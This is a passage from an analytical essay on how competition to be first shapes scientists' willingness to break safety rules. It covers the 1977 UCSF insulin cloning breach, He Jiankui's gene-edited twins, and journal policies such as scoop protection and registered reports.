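Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, gives the fullest account of the UCSF case. It draws mainly on Hall's book and reprints long extracts from a 1995 court decision about the university's insulin patents.

UCSF scientists had held back their work while they waited for NIH to certify pBR322, a plasmid that Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had designed. One of the two plasmids already certified, pCR1, had not worked for them. The new plasmid was easier to use, and its designers expected it to be less likely to spread between bacteria. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the director still had to certify it.

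| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | The committee approves pBR322. Boyer telephones the news to his laboratory, a colleague passes it on, and Axel Ullrich, a postdoc, starts work |
| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn at a laboratory meeting that NIH has not certified pBR322 |
| 1–2 March | An NIH official tells Goodman the same thing. Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
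| 9–15 March | Goodman discusses the result with Eli Lilly and Genentech |
| 16–19 March | Rutter telephones NIH's deputy director, and they agree that the team will destroy the bacteria |
| 18 April | NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9 |
| 9 May | The team submits a paper that says it used pMB9 |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |

Nobody disputes that the breach began as a mistake. Ullrich had been in the United States for six months and apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different. Another UCSF postdoc, Peter Seeburg, also used pBR322 too early, to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

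The dispute is about what happened next. UCSF's own biosafety committee reported that the team made no new clones after 4 February but went on growing and examining the ones it had. The committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this, and the 1995 court called it a knowing violation. (Cook-Deegan's preface says the team learned of the problem on 1 March, but the body of his paper gives 4 February, as the court did.)

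Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA. But in March 1977 they had sent each other identical registered letters in which they said they would keep it, and the judge believed the letters. He also found that the published results came from pBR322, not pMB9. For this he relied mainly on Gilbert, who showed that three published pieces of DNA began and ended exactly where three pieces in the pBR322 records did. Gilbert was an old rival from Harvard and not a neutral witness, but Ullrich and the university's own expert both agreed that a match on a fourth piece was highly unlikely to be a coincidence.

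The judge ruled that the university could not enforce the patent. On appeal, Lourie (1997), in *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed that part of the decision because the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent. The reversal did not clear the team of using pBR322, which Lourie wrote "appears to have been used".

The early start probably saved the team a few weeks. Ullrich took about six weeks to get from the telephone call to a confirmed gene. If he had waited for pMB9 and worked at the same speed, he would have finished around 1 June, three weeks after the team submitted its paper. Harvard's paper on rat insulin did not appear until August 1978. It reported a further step, bacteria that made the insulin precursor, so Harvard may have had the gene much earlier. Still, UCSF could well have come first even if it had obeyed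 the rule. Lourie called the theory that the university might have lost its lead by complying "unfounded speculation". But Ullrich couldn't know how far Harvard had got, and if he was like the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed, he overestimated the danger of being scooped.

### Harvard: a month in an English laboratory

Harvard's team faced more obstacles. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research until early 1977. Harvard was also still building its own P3 laboratory, so Gilbert borrowed one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

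Work with human insulin DNA was harder still because it required a P4 laboratory, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Gilbert's team went to Porton Down, a British centre for research on germ warfare. In DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalled a laboratory that could be sterilised completely if an alarm went off. The team spent a month there but failed to clone the human insulin gene.

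A speck of dry rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had apparently contaminated the human material while the team was preparing for the trip, so the scientists ended up with the rat gene again. At home they might have restarted within days, but they had only one chance at Porton Down.

The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the journey to Britain's less strict rules. If so, the team was partly avoiding American rules, not just complying with them. Both explanations could be true, since Britain may have had looser rules and a suitable laboratory. Judging by Gilbert's description, though, the experiment was very strictly contained, which was the purpose of the American rule.

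### City of Hope: building the gene from chemicals

Boyer was also a founder of Genentech. For the company's insulin project, he chose to build the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. In February 1977, Genentech signed a contract with Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope.

Insulin has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. Chemists who know the order of the amino acids can work out a DNA sequence that codes for them and assemble it piece by piece. The team first tested this method on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids. For insulin, it made a separate gene for each chain, grew the chains in different bacteria, purified them and joined them. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of another biotechnology project, records that Genentech announced its success on 6 September 1978.

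Synthetic genes bypassed the restrictions on human DNA, according to Yi. The distinction makes some sense, though it can look like a loophole. DNA taken from human tissue may carry unknown genes or a dormant virus, while a synthetic gene contains only what the chemists put into it. Using synthetic genes therefore removed one of the hazards that had made people nervous about human DNA, but it did not address the possible worry that bacteria making a human hormone might settle in somebody's gut.

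### What the race explains

All three teams were racing, so the race alone cannot explain why only one is known to have broken a rule. UCSF had pBR322 in the building, and the certified plasmid it had tried did not work. City of Hope had chemists who could make DNA. Harvard had access to a high-containment laboratory abroad, and it faced its strictest requirement later, when it moved on to human genes. Each team seems to have chosen the quickest route open to it, which at UCSF was forbidden.

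The race helps explain why UCSF didn't check. Cook-Deegan describes day-by-day, hour-by-hour competition, while the NIH committee met only once a quarter. Scientists often learned of certification decisions by telephone because they were too impatient to wait for a letter, and the NIH office in charge was "desperately understaffed". When Ullrich told Rutter he had heard that pBR322 was approved, Rutter agreed to the work without confirming it. One call to NIH would have taken almost no time and could have prevented the breach, so saving time doesn't fully explain the failure to check. People in a hurry may be less inclined to question good news.

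Competition better explains what happened after 4 February, when stopping would have meant setting aside a nearly finished result. Money may have mattered as much as credit by then. In notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March, Goodman wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Rutter later told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not driven the use of pBR322, and the 1995 court found that he had not been candid. We can't tell whether the team would have stopped without rivals, since scientists without competitors also dislike throwing away six weeks of work.

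### How well the rules and colleagues worked

The guidelines changed what people did. UCSF waited for a better plasmid before January and destroyed its bacteria in March, and Harvard's scientists went overseas to do their experiments. This counts against the strongest version of premise 5, in which competition overrides the rules.

The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee heard about the breach in May, as a rumour from a technician, and the full committee learned too little in June to realise that anyone had broken a rule. NIH's deputy director had known since March. Rutter testified that he had handled their conversation so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The head of the NIH office that oversaw recombinant DNA work apparently learned of the breach only on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned him. After Wade's story appeared,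 UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

Rivals can partly make up for this weakness because they have a reason to be suspicious. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under the guidelines when a Harvard group was taking much longer. The UCSF team had submitted its paper only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9, although a second attempt usually goes faster than a first. Their suspicion was closer to the vigilance Merton described than anything in the accident reports, but it came months after the experiment. The close comparison of the DNA came 18 years later, and only because of a lawsuit over money.

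Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, by contrast, openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary, but investigators concluded that he had followed the guidelines all along. NIH had held up his recombinant DNA funding for five months after an environmental group found that the agency had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Oversight in 1977 evidently caught missing paperwork more easily than an actual breach.

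### Were the rules too strict?

The case against the guidelines is fairly strong. Most of the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which shaped the rules, were molecular biologists. Johnson, in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), argued that regulators around the world had to relax the restrictions once experts in infectious disease, containment and risk assessment took part and people had more practical experience. Johnson worked for Eli Lilly, which was selling the insulin, but Cook-Deegan, who had no such interest, also concluded that the feared biohazards had not proved substantial.

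The UCSF breach created no known hazard. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available and safer than pMB9, the plasmid the team was allowed to use instead. If the team did repeat the experiment with pMB9, obeying the rule made the work slightly more dangerous.

Breaking a safety rule therefore does not always mean accepting a large risk. A rule has to cover many laboratories before anyone knows which experiments are dangerous, so it will forbid some that turn out to be harmless. Still, the good result in May does not fully excuse what the team did in February. The designers of pBR322 had sound reasons to think it safe, but the safety tests were not finished. By the definition used here, the team accepted a risk, though probably a small one, because it went ahead while a possible hazard was still being checked.

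It also matters who judges whether a new plasmid is harmless, because a team in a race has a motive to believe that its own is. If most new plasmids are harmless, a team that skips the review will usually turn out to be right, just as a laboratory that skips a precaution usually has no accident.

The UCSF team exposed other scientists to a political risk as well. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach in the spring of 1977 might have led to a stricter law. That law would also have restricted the teams at Harvard and City of Hope, which hadn't taken the same shortcut.

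Avoiding a safety rule can also be more dangerous than obeying it. In 1979 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed treating inherited blood disorders by putting new genes into patients' blood cells. He planned to cut the DNA into fragments to escape review under the recombinant DNA guidelines. Genentech had also chosen a method the rules did not cover, but Cook-Deegan judges that Cline's fragments were arguably riskier for patients and less likely to help them. Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The university let him reject direct rivals as reviewers, and the four experts it chose all called the experiment premature.

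In July 1980 he treated two patients anyway, in Israel and Italy. He used intact recombinant DNA after telling both of them that he would not. He also irradiated their bone marrow to make room for the altered cells, a step that nobody had tested as part of this treatment. Both patients lived for more than a decade, helped by other treatments.

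## He Jiankui's edited babies and the wish to be first

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui (his surname is He) announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He put other people at greater risk than any of the insulin teams did, although nobody has identified a rival who was close to doing the same. If he did it to be first, then the wish to be first can lead a scientist to risk other people's lives even without a race.

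### The experiment

He Jiankui earned a doctorate at Rice University and then worked at Stanford for Stephen Quake, an expert on reading DNA. In 2012 he moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he also founded the company Direct Genomics. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reconstructed the case for *Science* from documents, a video and interviews with people who had known of the plan.

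CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) credits Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University with first reporting its use on human embryos, in 2015. He Jiankui wanted to use it on embryos that would become children. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Some people inherit a version, delta 32, that lacks 32 letters of DNA. Two copies make a person much more resistant to HIV, though, as *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* notes, some strains enter through a different protein.

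He Jiankui recruited couples in which only the man had HIV. The editing was meant to protect the child from infection later in life, not to prevent transmission from the father, since washing the sperm already did that.

China did not allow people with HIV to have assisted reproduction, so the experiment may have been the couples' only way to get it. MIT Technology Review's *China’s CRISPR babies* (2019) printed excerpts from He Jiankui's unpublished paper with comments from four experts. One of them, the fertility doctor Jeanne O'Brien, asked whether the parents were "free from undue coercion".

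On 10 June 2017, He Jiankui and a postdoc took two couples through the consent forms in a 50-minute meeting. Six more couples joined later. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that, according to provincial investigators, other people took blood tests in the volunteers' place, one couple withdrew, five did not conceive and two did. The first pregnancy produced twins, whom He called Lulu and Nana, born in October 2018. The second produced a third child.

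### What the embryo data showed

The team's edits were new and might or might not stop HIV, although the unpublished paper claims that they reproduced the natural mutation. Nana had edits in both copies of the gene, but her sister had an edit in only one, which would give her partial resistance at best.

Before starting a pregnancy, the team could have checked whether the edits gave resistance to HIV. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist who read the paper, described a standard test in which researchers make the same edits in immune cells in a dish and expose the cells to HIV. The embryos could have stayed frozen in the meantime. Instead, the team planned to test the girls' blood after birth.

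The data also suggest mosaicism, in which cells of the same embryo carry different edits. If so, some of a girl's cells may be resistant to HIV while others are not. He Jiankui knew of the problem from his work on animal embryos, but the paper reports only that the team looked for mosaicism, not what it found.

Mosaicism makes a second danger, off-target changes, harder to rule out. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, which can cause cancer or other illness. The team took a few cells from each embryo, searched their DNA and reported a single off-target change. But the twins grew from the remaining cells, which could have carried other changes. Urnov pointed out that nobody can exclude this without destroying the embryo to examine every cell.

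This counts as risk acceptance because He Jiankui had described the hazard himself. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he listed CRISPR's unsolved problems and said that making gene-edited people before solving them would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied for ethics approval to make them. His remarks are a record of what he knew beforehand, which the investigators of the laboratory accidents mostly had to guess.

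### Who carried the risk, and which rules he broke

Nearly all the physical risk fell on the children, who could not consent, and on any descendants who inherit the edits. Some also fell on the women who had edited embryos implanted. Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy*, summarising a *New Yorker* article, says there were six. This distribution of risk supports premise 4, that the harm is largely external, much more strongly than anything in the accident reports. But the harm is still uncertain. A year after the announcement, no independent scientist had confirmed the edits or published anything on the children's health.

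China's guidelines already prohibited the clinical use of edited embryos, mainly because nobody could show that it was safe or effective, according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*. He Jiankui also evaded the rule on HIV and fertility treatment, and he registered the trial publicly only after the twins' birth. The Guangdong investigators called his ethics certificate a fake. The hospital named on it said that its committee had never met to discuss the matter and that the signatures were probably forged. Cohen noted that the investigators published no proof, and that the committee's chairman had once been a director of Direct Genomics. South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports the court's finding that some doctors implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited.

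International guidance was looser. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui later told a bioethicist that he had complied with all of them. That is hard to believe, because two of the scientists he confided in, Craig Mello and Matthew Porteus, told him he wasn't meeting any real medical need.

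### How the news came out

He had meant to present the births as a triumph. In April 2018, when a woman was already pregnant, he asked Ryan Ferrell, an American public relations specialist, to work for him full time. They recorded videos for YouTube and gave the Associated Press early access to the story. By about 19 November, the team had sent its paper to *Nature*.

*Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials, so He Jiankui posted a description of his trial in China's registry on 8 November. A reporter found it, and MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) broke the story on 25 November, two days before an international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The registration he needed to get credit exposed the experiment, but only after the twins were born.

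He released the videos within hours and spoke at the summit on 28 November, where he disclosed the second pregnancy. More than 100 Chinese scientists called the work crazy. The summit's organisers said the risks were "too great to permit clinical trials" for now, but also wrote that it was time to define a path towards such trials. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes both statements.

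His university dismissed him on 21 January 2019, the day Guangdong announced its findings, as Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University* reports. On 30 December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received shorter sentences, and Qin's was suspended. All three pleaded guilty.

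### Evidence that he wanted to be first

The official findings cite ambition as a motive. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) quotes the court as saying that the three men acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", a phrase Xinhua had also used for the inquiry in January. The South China Morning Post says they craved "fame and fortune", while China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) mentions only profits. These are probably translations of one stock phrase, so the word "fame" is weak evidence of motive. The court also heard the case in private, and blaming one man's vanity was convenient for the institutions that had recruited and funded him.

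His writing from before the scandal is better evidence. His ethics application of March 2017 promised a "great science and medicine achievement" and compared it with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), noting that IVF had won a Nobel Prize, which an ethics committee had no need to know. In a text message in the weeks before the news broke, he said he had decided to announce the births around 20 November, just before the summit. Steve Lombardi, a consultant seeking investors for him, concluded that he "probably wants to make a splash".

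The publicity work is more ambiguous. Somebody who expected an outcry would also hire a press adviser, and Ferrell says his client had by then begun to understand how serious his actions were. In January 2019 He Jiankui wrote to the bioethicist William Hurlbut that he had "pushed too quickly into a first-of-kind clinical study", but he didn't say what had made him hurry.

### Money, country and conviction

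The court thought He Jiankui had seen a business opportunity as early as 2016. In August 2017 he asked Lombardi to find backers for a company offering "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand, and a year later he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, who runs a large fertility centre in New York. But he backed out of the investor meetings in January 2018, and Ferrell says he never cared much for wealth and expected embryo editing to hurt Direct Genomics. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* lists his financial ties to companies among the details that remain unclear. His financial motives and his wish to be first are hard to separate, because the world's first edited babies would also have been a powerful advertisement for such a clinic.

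National ambition may have encouraged He Jiankui. Shenzhen had paid to bring him back from America, and a central government programme for top talent had admitted him. Two people close to him say he discussed the date of the announcement with a district deputy mayor. An early state media report hailed the births as a national success but was later deleted. The geneticist George Church thinks the Chinese government must have known all along, though he offers no direct evidence and the government later imprisoned He Jiankui.

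He may also have believed he was doing good. He spoke of sparing children the stigma of HIV, rejected editing for intelligence or looks, and planned to monitor the twins for 18 years and pay for their health insurance. I find that motive believable, but it doesn't explain the missing test.

Someone mainly concerned with protecting children from HIV would want to know whether the edits did so. Rita Vassena, an IVF specialist who read the paper, called it "an experiment in search of a purpose". Lombardi similarly described a plan to show that editing worked on CCR5 and then move on to heart disease and other conditions. On that account, the twins were a demonstration, for which being first mattered most.

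### The people who knew

Ferrell has listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. Their silence helps explain how He Jiankui was able to carry out the study, though not why he wanted to.

Several of them objected. Porteus spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why the experiment was wrong and assumed he had dissuaded him, not realising the trial was already under way. Mello warned him that he was risking the child's health, and wrote that he would rather not be kept informed. Quake says he advised against the experiment and then urged proper ethical review, but when he heard of the pregnancy he wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that scientists defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions.

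Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told He Jiankui early on that the idea was nuts. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), He kept detailed records of who supported him and told Jaenisch nothing more. A scientist who does this will hear less and less criticism, even if most of his colleagues disapprove. The case is strong evidence against premise 5. Colleagues noticed the danger, and some told He so plainly, but their objections changed nothing because they were private and he could stop calling.

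### A race without a known rival

As far as anyone knows, He Jiankui was not in a priority race. In July 2026, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) still described him as the "first and only known researcher" to engineer human embryos for implantation. This doesn't rule out rivals in 2018, since a team close behind him would have had good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to him.

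Fear of a rival and the wish to be first are easy to confuse, but they lead to different behaviour. Fear of a rival is the worry that a particular competitor, or somebody in a crowded field, will get there first. The wish to be first is the desire to do something nobody has done, and a scientist can have it even without competitors.

| | Fear of a rival | Wish to be first | What He Jiankui did |
|---|---|---|---|
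| Choice of project | Something others are already attempting | Something undone, perhaps because rules forbid it | Chose a step that most of the field was holding back from |
| Secrecy | Hides the work from competitors | Hides it from people who could stop it | Confided in several gene-editing experts; deceived doctors and officials |
| Announcement | As soon as possible | Where it will win the most acclaim | Picked a date just before a summit, though advisers pressed him to wait for a journal |
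| If the rival drops out | Slows down | Carries on | Nobody knows |

The wish to be first fits He Jiankui's conduct better, though not perfectly. At a CRISPR conference in July 2017, he presented his embryo work but did not mention the trial. The audience included possible critics as well as possible competitors, so he may have kept quiet to avoid either group's attention.

In Hill and Stein's model, a project's importance makes a scientist hurry only if it attracts rivals. The wish to be first should therefore affect which project a scientist chooses more than how fast he works. This is a problem for safety rules that rely on voluntary restraint, because if every careful laboratory holds back, a scientist willing to break the rules can still be first and has no competitors. According to *Jiankui He* (Getz, Dellaire and Baylis, 2018), the CRISPR researcher Sam Sternberg had long suspected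 that somebody would rush to claim the "prize" of being first.

The two motives can also combine. He Jiankui told the 2017 conference that heritable editing would happen "in the near future". If he believed that, he may have expected better-equipped laboratories to attempt it as soon as the rules allowed. Suppose he thought there was a 2% chance each month that someone else would produce an edited baby first (an invented figure). Waiting three months to test the edits on cells would leave him a 94% chance of still being first, but waiting eight years for a safer technique would reduce that chance to 14%.

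A scientist who insisted on solving mosaicism before editing babies would still be waiting about eight years after He's experiment. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They avoided the chromosome damage that CRISPR had caused, but many embryos were still mosaic (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). The researchers themselves called clinical use "premature" (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*).

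Even a remote fear of being overtaken could explain why he didn't wait for the technology to mature. It explains the missing cell test much less well, because that test would have shortened his lead only slightly. He may have avoided it because a bad result would have taken away his justification for the experiment.

### Whether being first paid

Premise 1 holds that credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first. People still name He Jiankui as the first to edit babies' genes, but as a warning, and he did not get the rewards of being first. *Nature* cancelled its review of his paper the day after the story broke. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, sent the paper to 11 reviewers. Church, who was one of them, says the journal rejected it. Chemistry World reports that He Jiankui and his two colleagues received lifetime bans from reproductive medicine and research.

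The case therefore shows a limit to premise 1, because scientists can withhold credit from a discovery if they are appalled by how somebody made it. It does less damage to the argument as a whole, because scientists act on the credit they expect. He Jiankui had some warning, since leading Western journals had rejected Huang's embryo paper in 2015, partly on ethical grounds, and an adviser had asked He why he would risk his career this way. But he also had the example of IVF, which went from scandal to Nobel Prize. Howard Bauchner, then editor of *JAMA*, similarly said that early breakthroughs often look unethical and that this changes over time. A scientist who believes this will expect condemnation only to delay credit.

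He Jiankui apparently still wants to be first. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian account of an interview he gave to *The New York Times* in January 2026, says he lives at a government-backed research centre near Beijing, in an apartment provided by an unnamed sponsor. The authorities have taken his passport. He says that he experiments only on mice, looking for ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease and a form of muscular dystrophy, and that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen has offered him a post. He does not apologise for his work. He says people were not ready for it, and he expects China to recognise him as a pioneer in time. According to the Taiwanese newspaper report 自由時報's *滿血復活？首創「基改嬰兒」賀建奎* (2026), he also predicted that Chinese gene editing would dominate the world as the country's electric cars have.

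The Stanford law professor Henry Greely, who later wrote a book on the case, *CRISPR People*, wanted scientific leaders to make an example of such conduct. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) called on them to enforce deterrence and create ways to disclose what they learn. Disclosure may be harder, and without it journals can't refuse credit for misconduct they don't know about. McCarthy describes a girl's death in a Chinese gene-editing trial in 2025, which involved changes she could not have passed on. The hospital's ethics board found the death "definitely related" to the treatment, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public, and *Nature* published results from related research.

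### The companies that want to try again

At least two American startups, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, are working towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. NPR visited Origin's laboratory in September 2026 for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company tests its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and Origin hopes its data will persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments.

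Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release but says he has no part in the company. She promises to go slowly, with independent oversight, and says safety must come first. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired He Jiankui's session in Hong Kong, worries that Origin is "rushing ahead too fast" and that a mistake would set back the whole field. He Jiankui gave the same warning in 2017, after he had enrolled his first two couples. He showed his audience an article about Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial, and said that "a single case of failure may kill the entire field".

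Tie may well mean what she says, but outsiders will learn more from whether Origin submits to inspection than from its promises. He Jiankui had no known competitor in 2018, whereas Origin and Preventive know about each other.

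## Scoop protection, shared credit and coordinated announcement

Rivals who know about each other can agree to wait, and journals can reduce how much a scientist loses by finishing second. In the worked example, a month-long precaution reduces the value of a scientist's project by 6.8% if the loser of the race gets nothing, 2.6% if the loser keeps 80% of the credit, and 2.0% if she has no rival. A remedy can make this reduction smaller by giving the loser more credit, making it harder for a rival to overtake the scientist, or changing who chooses the publication date.

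### Giving the runner-up more credit

Scoop protection is a journal's promise not to reject a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before. Most of the penalty for being scooped seems to come from journals, so they are a sensible place to start. In races where both teams published in ranked journals, Hill and Stein found that the scooped paper got 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when they compared papers in the same journal. That comparison may overstate how much scoop protection would help, because scooped papers that reach a top journal are atypical. In *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% of scooped papers were already under review when the rival's paper came out.

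The editors of *PLOS Biology* set out the best-known scoop protection policy in *The importance of being second* (2018). They gave scientists six months to submit a paper after a rival published the same result or posted it as a preprint (a paper put online before peer review). PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). Other publishers offer different terms.

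| Publisher or journal | Rival publishes before the team submits | Rival publishes after the team submits |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS journals | Protected for six months; editors may allow longer if the team had posted a preprint | Protected |
| EMBO Press | Protected if the team had already posted a preprint | Protected |
| *Nature Communications* | Editors decide how long a gap is reasonable | Protected |
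| *eLife* | Editors choose which papers to review, then publish all of those | No rejection after review |

The PLOS terms come from *Complementary Research*. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* adds that the second paper must be at least as rigorous as the first, and that the journal will not consider "placeholder" studies. The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and big biology* (2016) reported that EMBO Press required authors to submit within four months of posting their preprint. EMBO now gives no time limit and also welcomes notable replications. *Nature Communications* announced its terms in *Strength in numbers* (2020).

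*eLife* has changed the most. In *Scientific Publishing*, Marder (2017) wrote that its editors would not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared "a few weeks or months earlier". In 2020 the journal extended this promise to cover rivals' preprints, so that scientists would not feel pushed to post their own too soon (Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues, *Publishing in the time of COVID-19*, 2020). Since January 2023 it has published every paper it sends for review, together with the reviews, as "Reviewed Preprints" (eLife, 2023). Editors still choose which papers to review, but according to *eLife* they now ask whether public reviews would be useful to a broad community, instead of whether the findings are significant. A second paper on the same result could still seem less useful to review than the first.

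For safety, the most important feature of scoop protection is when it begins. A team that has submitted its paper or posted a preprint has usually finished the dangerous part of the work. EMBO's protection starts only then, so it reassures authors but does little for a team deciding whether to wait a month for a containment room. PLOS gives a scooped team six months to submit, which covers teams that are still doing experiments.

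Judging by the worked example, such a window could help a great deal. Suppose a scientist who is scooped keeps full credit if she submits within six months of the rival's paper, and gets none after that. She can then plan to take the full 12.0 months, as she would without a rival, because she will have six months' warning if the rival publishes. She has to cut the work short only if the rival publishes in the first six months, which has a 26% chance. A one-month precaution then reduces the project's value to her by 2.7%, compared with 6.8% without the window.

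Real scientists would gain less than this, because a journal can't make readers treat the second paper like the first. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations between papers that came out within a month of each other, but a citation penalty of about 50% when the second paper was eight months behind, though slower teams may also have had weaker papers. A team that uses all six months of protection could still lose a good deal of credit.

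### Whether scientists use the protection

*Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) describes one of the first uses of the PLOS policy. On 21 February 2018, Jacob Corn's laboratory at Berkeley had finished the text of a paper showing that some guide molecules used in CRISPR editing set off an immune reaction in cells. Two days later, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had published much the same finding. He assumed his own paper would go unpublished until an editor at *PLOS Biology* told him about the new policy. He submitted the paper on 26 February without further experiments, and the journal accepted it. Kim was pleased to have his result confirmed.

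The policy rescued a postdoc's work, but it can't have affected the laboratory's pace, because Corn didn't know about the policy until the race was over. Scoop protection can slow a team down only if the team knows about it beforehand and expects to publish in a journal that offers it. A team hoping to publish in *Science* may consider *PLOS Biology* second best.

*The importance of being second*, a later PLOS blog post about extending the policy, calls the *PLOS Biology* editors' experience "exemplary" and the scooped papers thorough. It gives no figures for how many authors used the policy and no evidence that they took longer over their work. Such policies have lasted, and *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication*, from 2026, describes a similar one at *Molecular Oncology*. But publishing scooped papers still carries some stigma. When Hill and Stein asked one publisher for its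 submission dates, it offered the data only anonymously because it was worried about showing publicly that it printed scooped papers.

Correcting scientists' beliefs might reduce risk-taking as much as changing the rules. Structural biologists expect to lose far more from being scooped than they really do. In the worked example, correcting that mistake would reduce the loss they expect from spending a month on safety from 4.3% of the project's value to 2.6%. Scoop protection can also add less in structural biology than its supporters may think, because scientists who are scooped already keep about 80% of the value.

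The winner's share of citations depends on how well known each laboratory is. Hill and Stein found that a little-known laboratory got only 46% of the pair's citations when it beat a well-known one, while the well-known laboratory got 65% when it won. Reducing the reward for coming first could therefore leave a little-known laboratory with less protection against a famous rival, since being first is one of the few advantages it can have.

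Journals also control only some of the rewards for being first. In 1977 the San Francisco insulin team was considering a patent as well as a paper, and no editor could have promised it a share of a rival's patent.

### Securing the result earlier

A registered report is a paper that a journal provisionally accepts before there are any results. The scientist submits her question and methods, and reviewers assess them before she starts. If they approve, the journal later judges the paper mainly on whether she followed the plan, not on how the experiment turned out. *PLOS Biology* calls these papers "preregistered research articles". She can then spend a month training a student without much fear of losing her place in the journal, though a rival could still publish first and become known as the discoverer.

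Registered reports suit well-defined questions better than open-ended exploration. They also move some of the competition to an earlier stage, because *PLOS Biology* still requires the plan to be original, and two teams could race to submit one. But they have a safety advantage that no other journal policy offers: outsiders read the methods before anyone carries them out. A reviewer could ask how the team will contain a virus while the plan can still be changed. Journals would have to ask for this, because reviewers now look mainly for flaws in the design.

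Preregistration is a weaker version, in which scientists record their plan publicly but no journal promises to publish the results. In the survey of psychologists for *Registered report*, 37% of those who had never preregistered a study feared being scooped if they did. Among those who had preregistered, 4.7% (nine people) said they had been scooped. Scientists can also keep the plan hidden until a chosen date, much like the sealed envelope that Bouligand left with the French Academy.

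Top journals take about 120 days to accept a structural biology paper, according to Hill and Stein, and a rival can publish during that time. A preprint protects the finished result by putting a public date on the claim at the start of that period. Paul Ginsparg, who helped found the physics server arXiv, was asked whether scooping discouraged physicists from using preprints. He replied that "it can't happen", because physicists accept the posting date as proof of priority. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* (2021) quotes him and announces that 17 journals would protect authors for four months after they posted a preprint. The policy covered papers sent through Review Commons, a shared peer-review service, and let authors see the reviews before posting.

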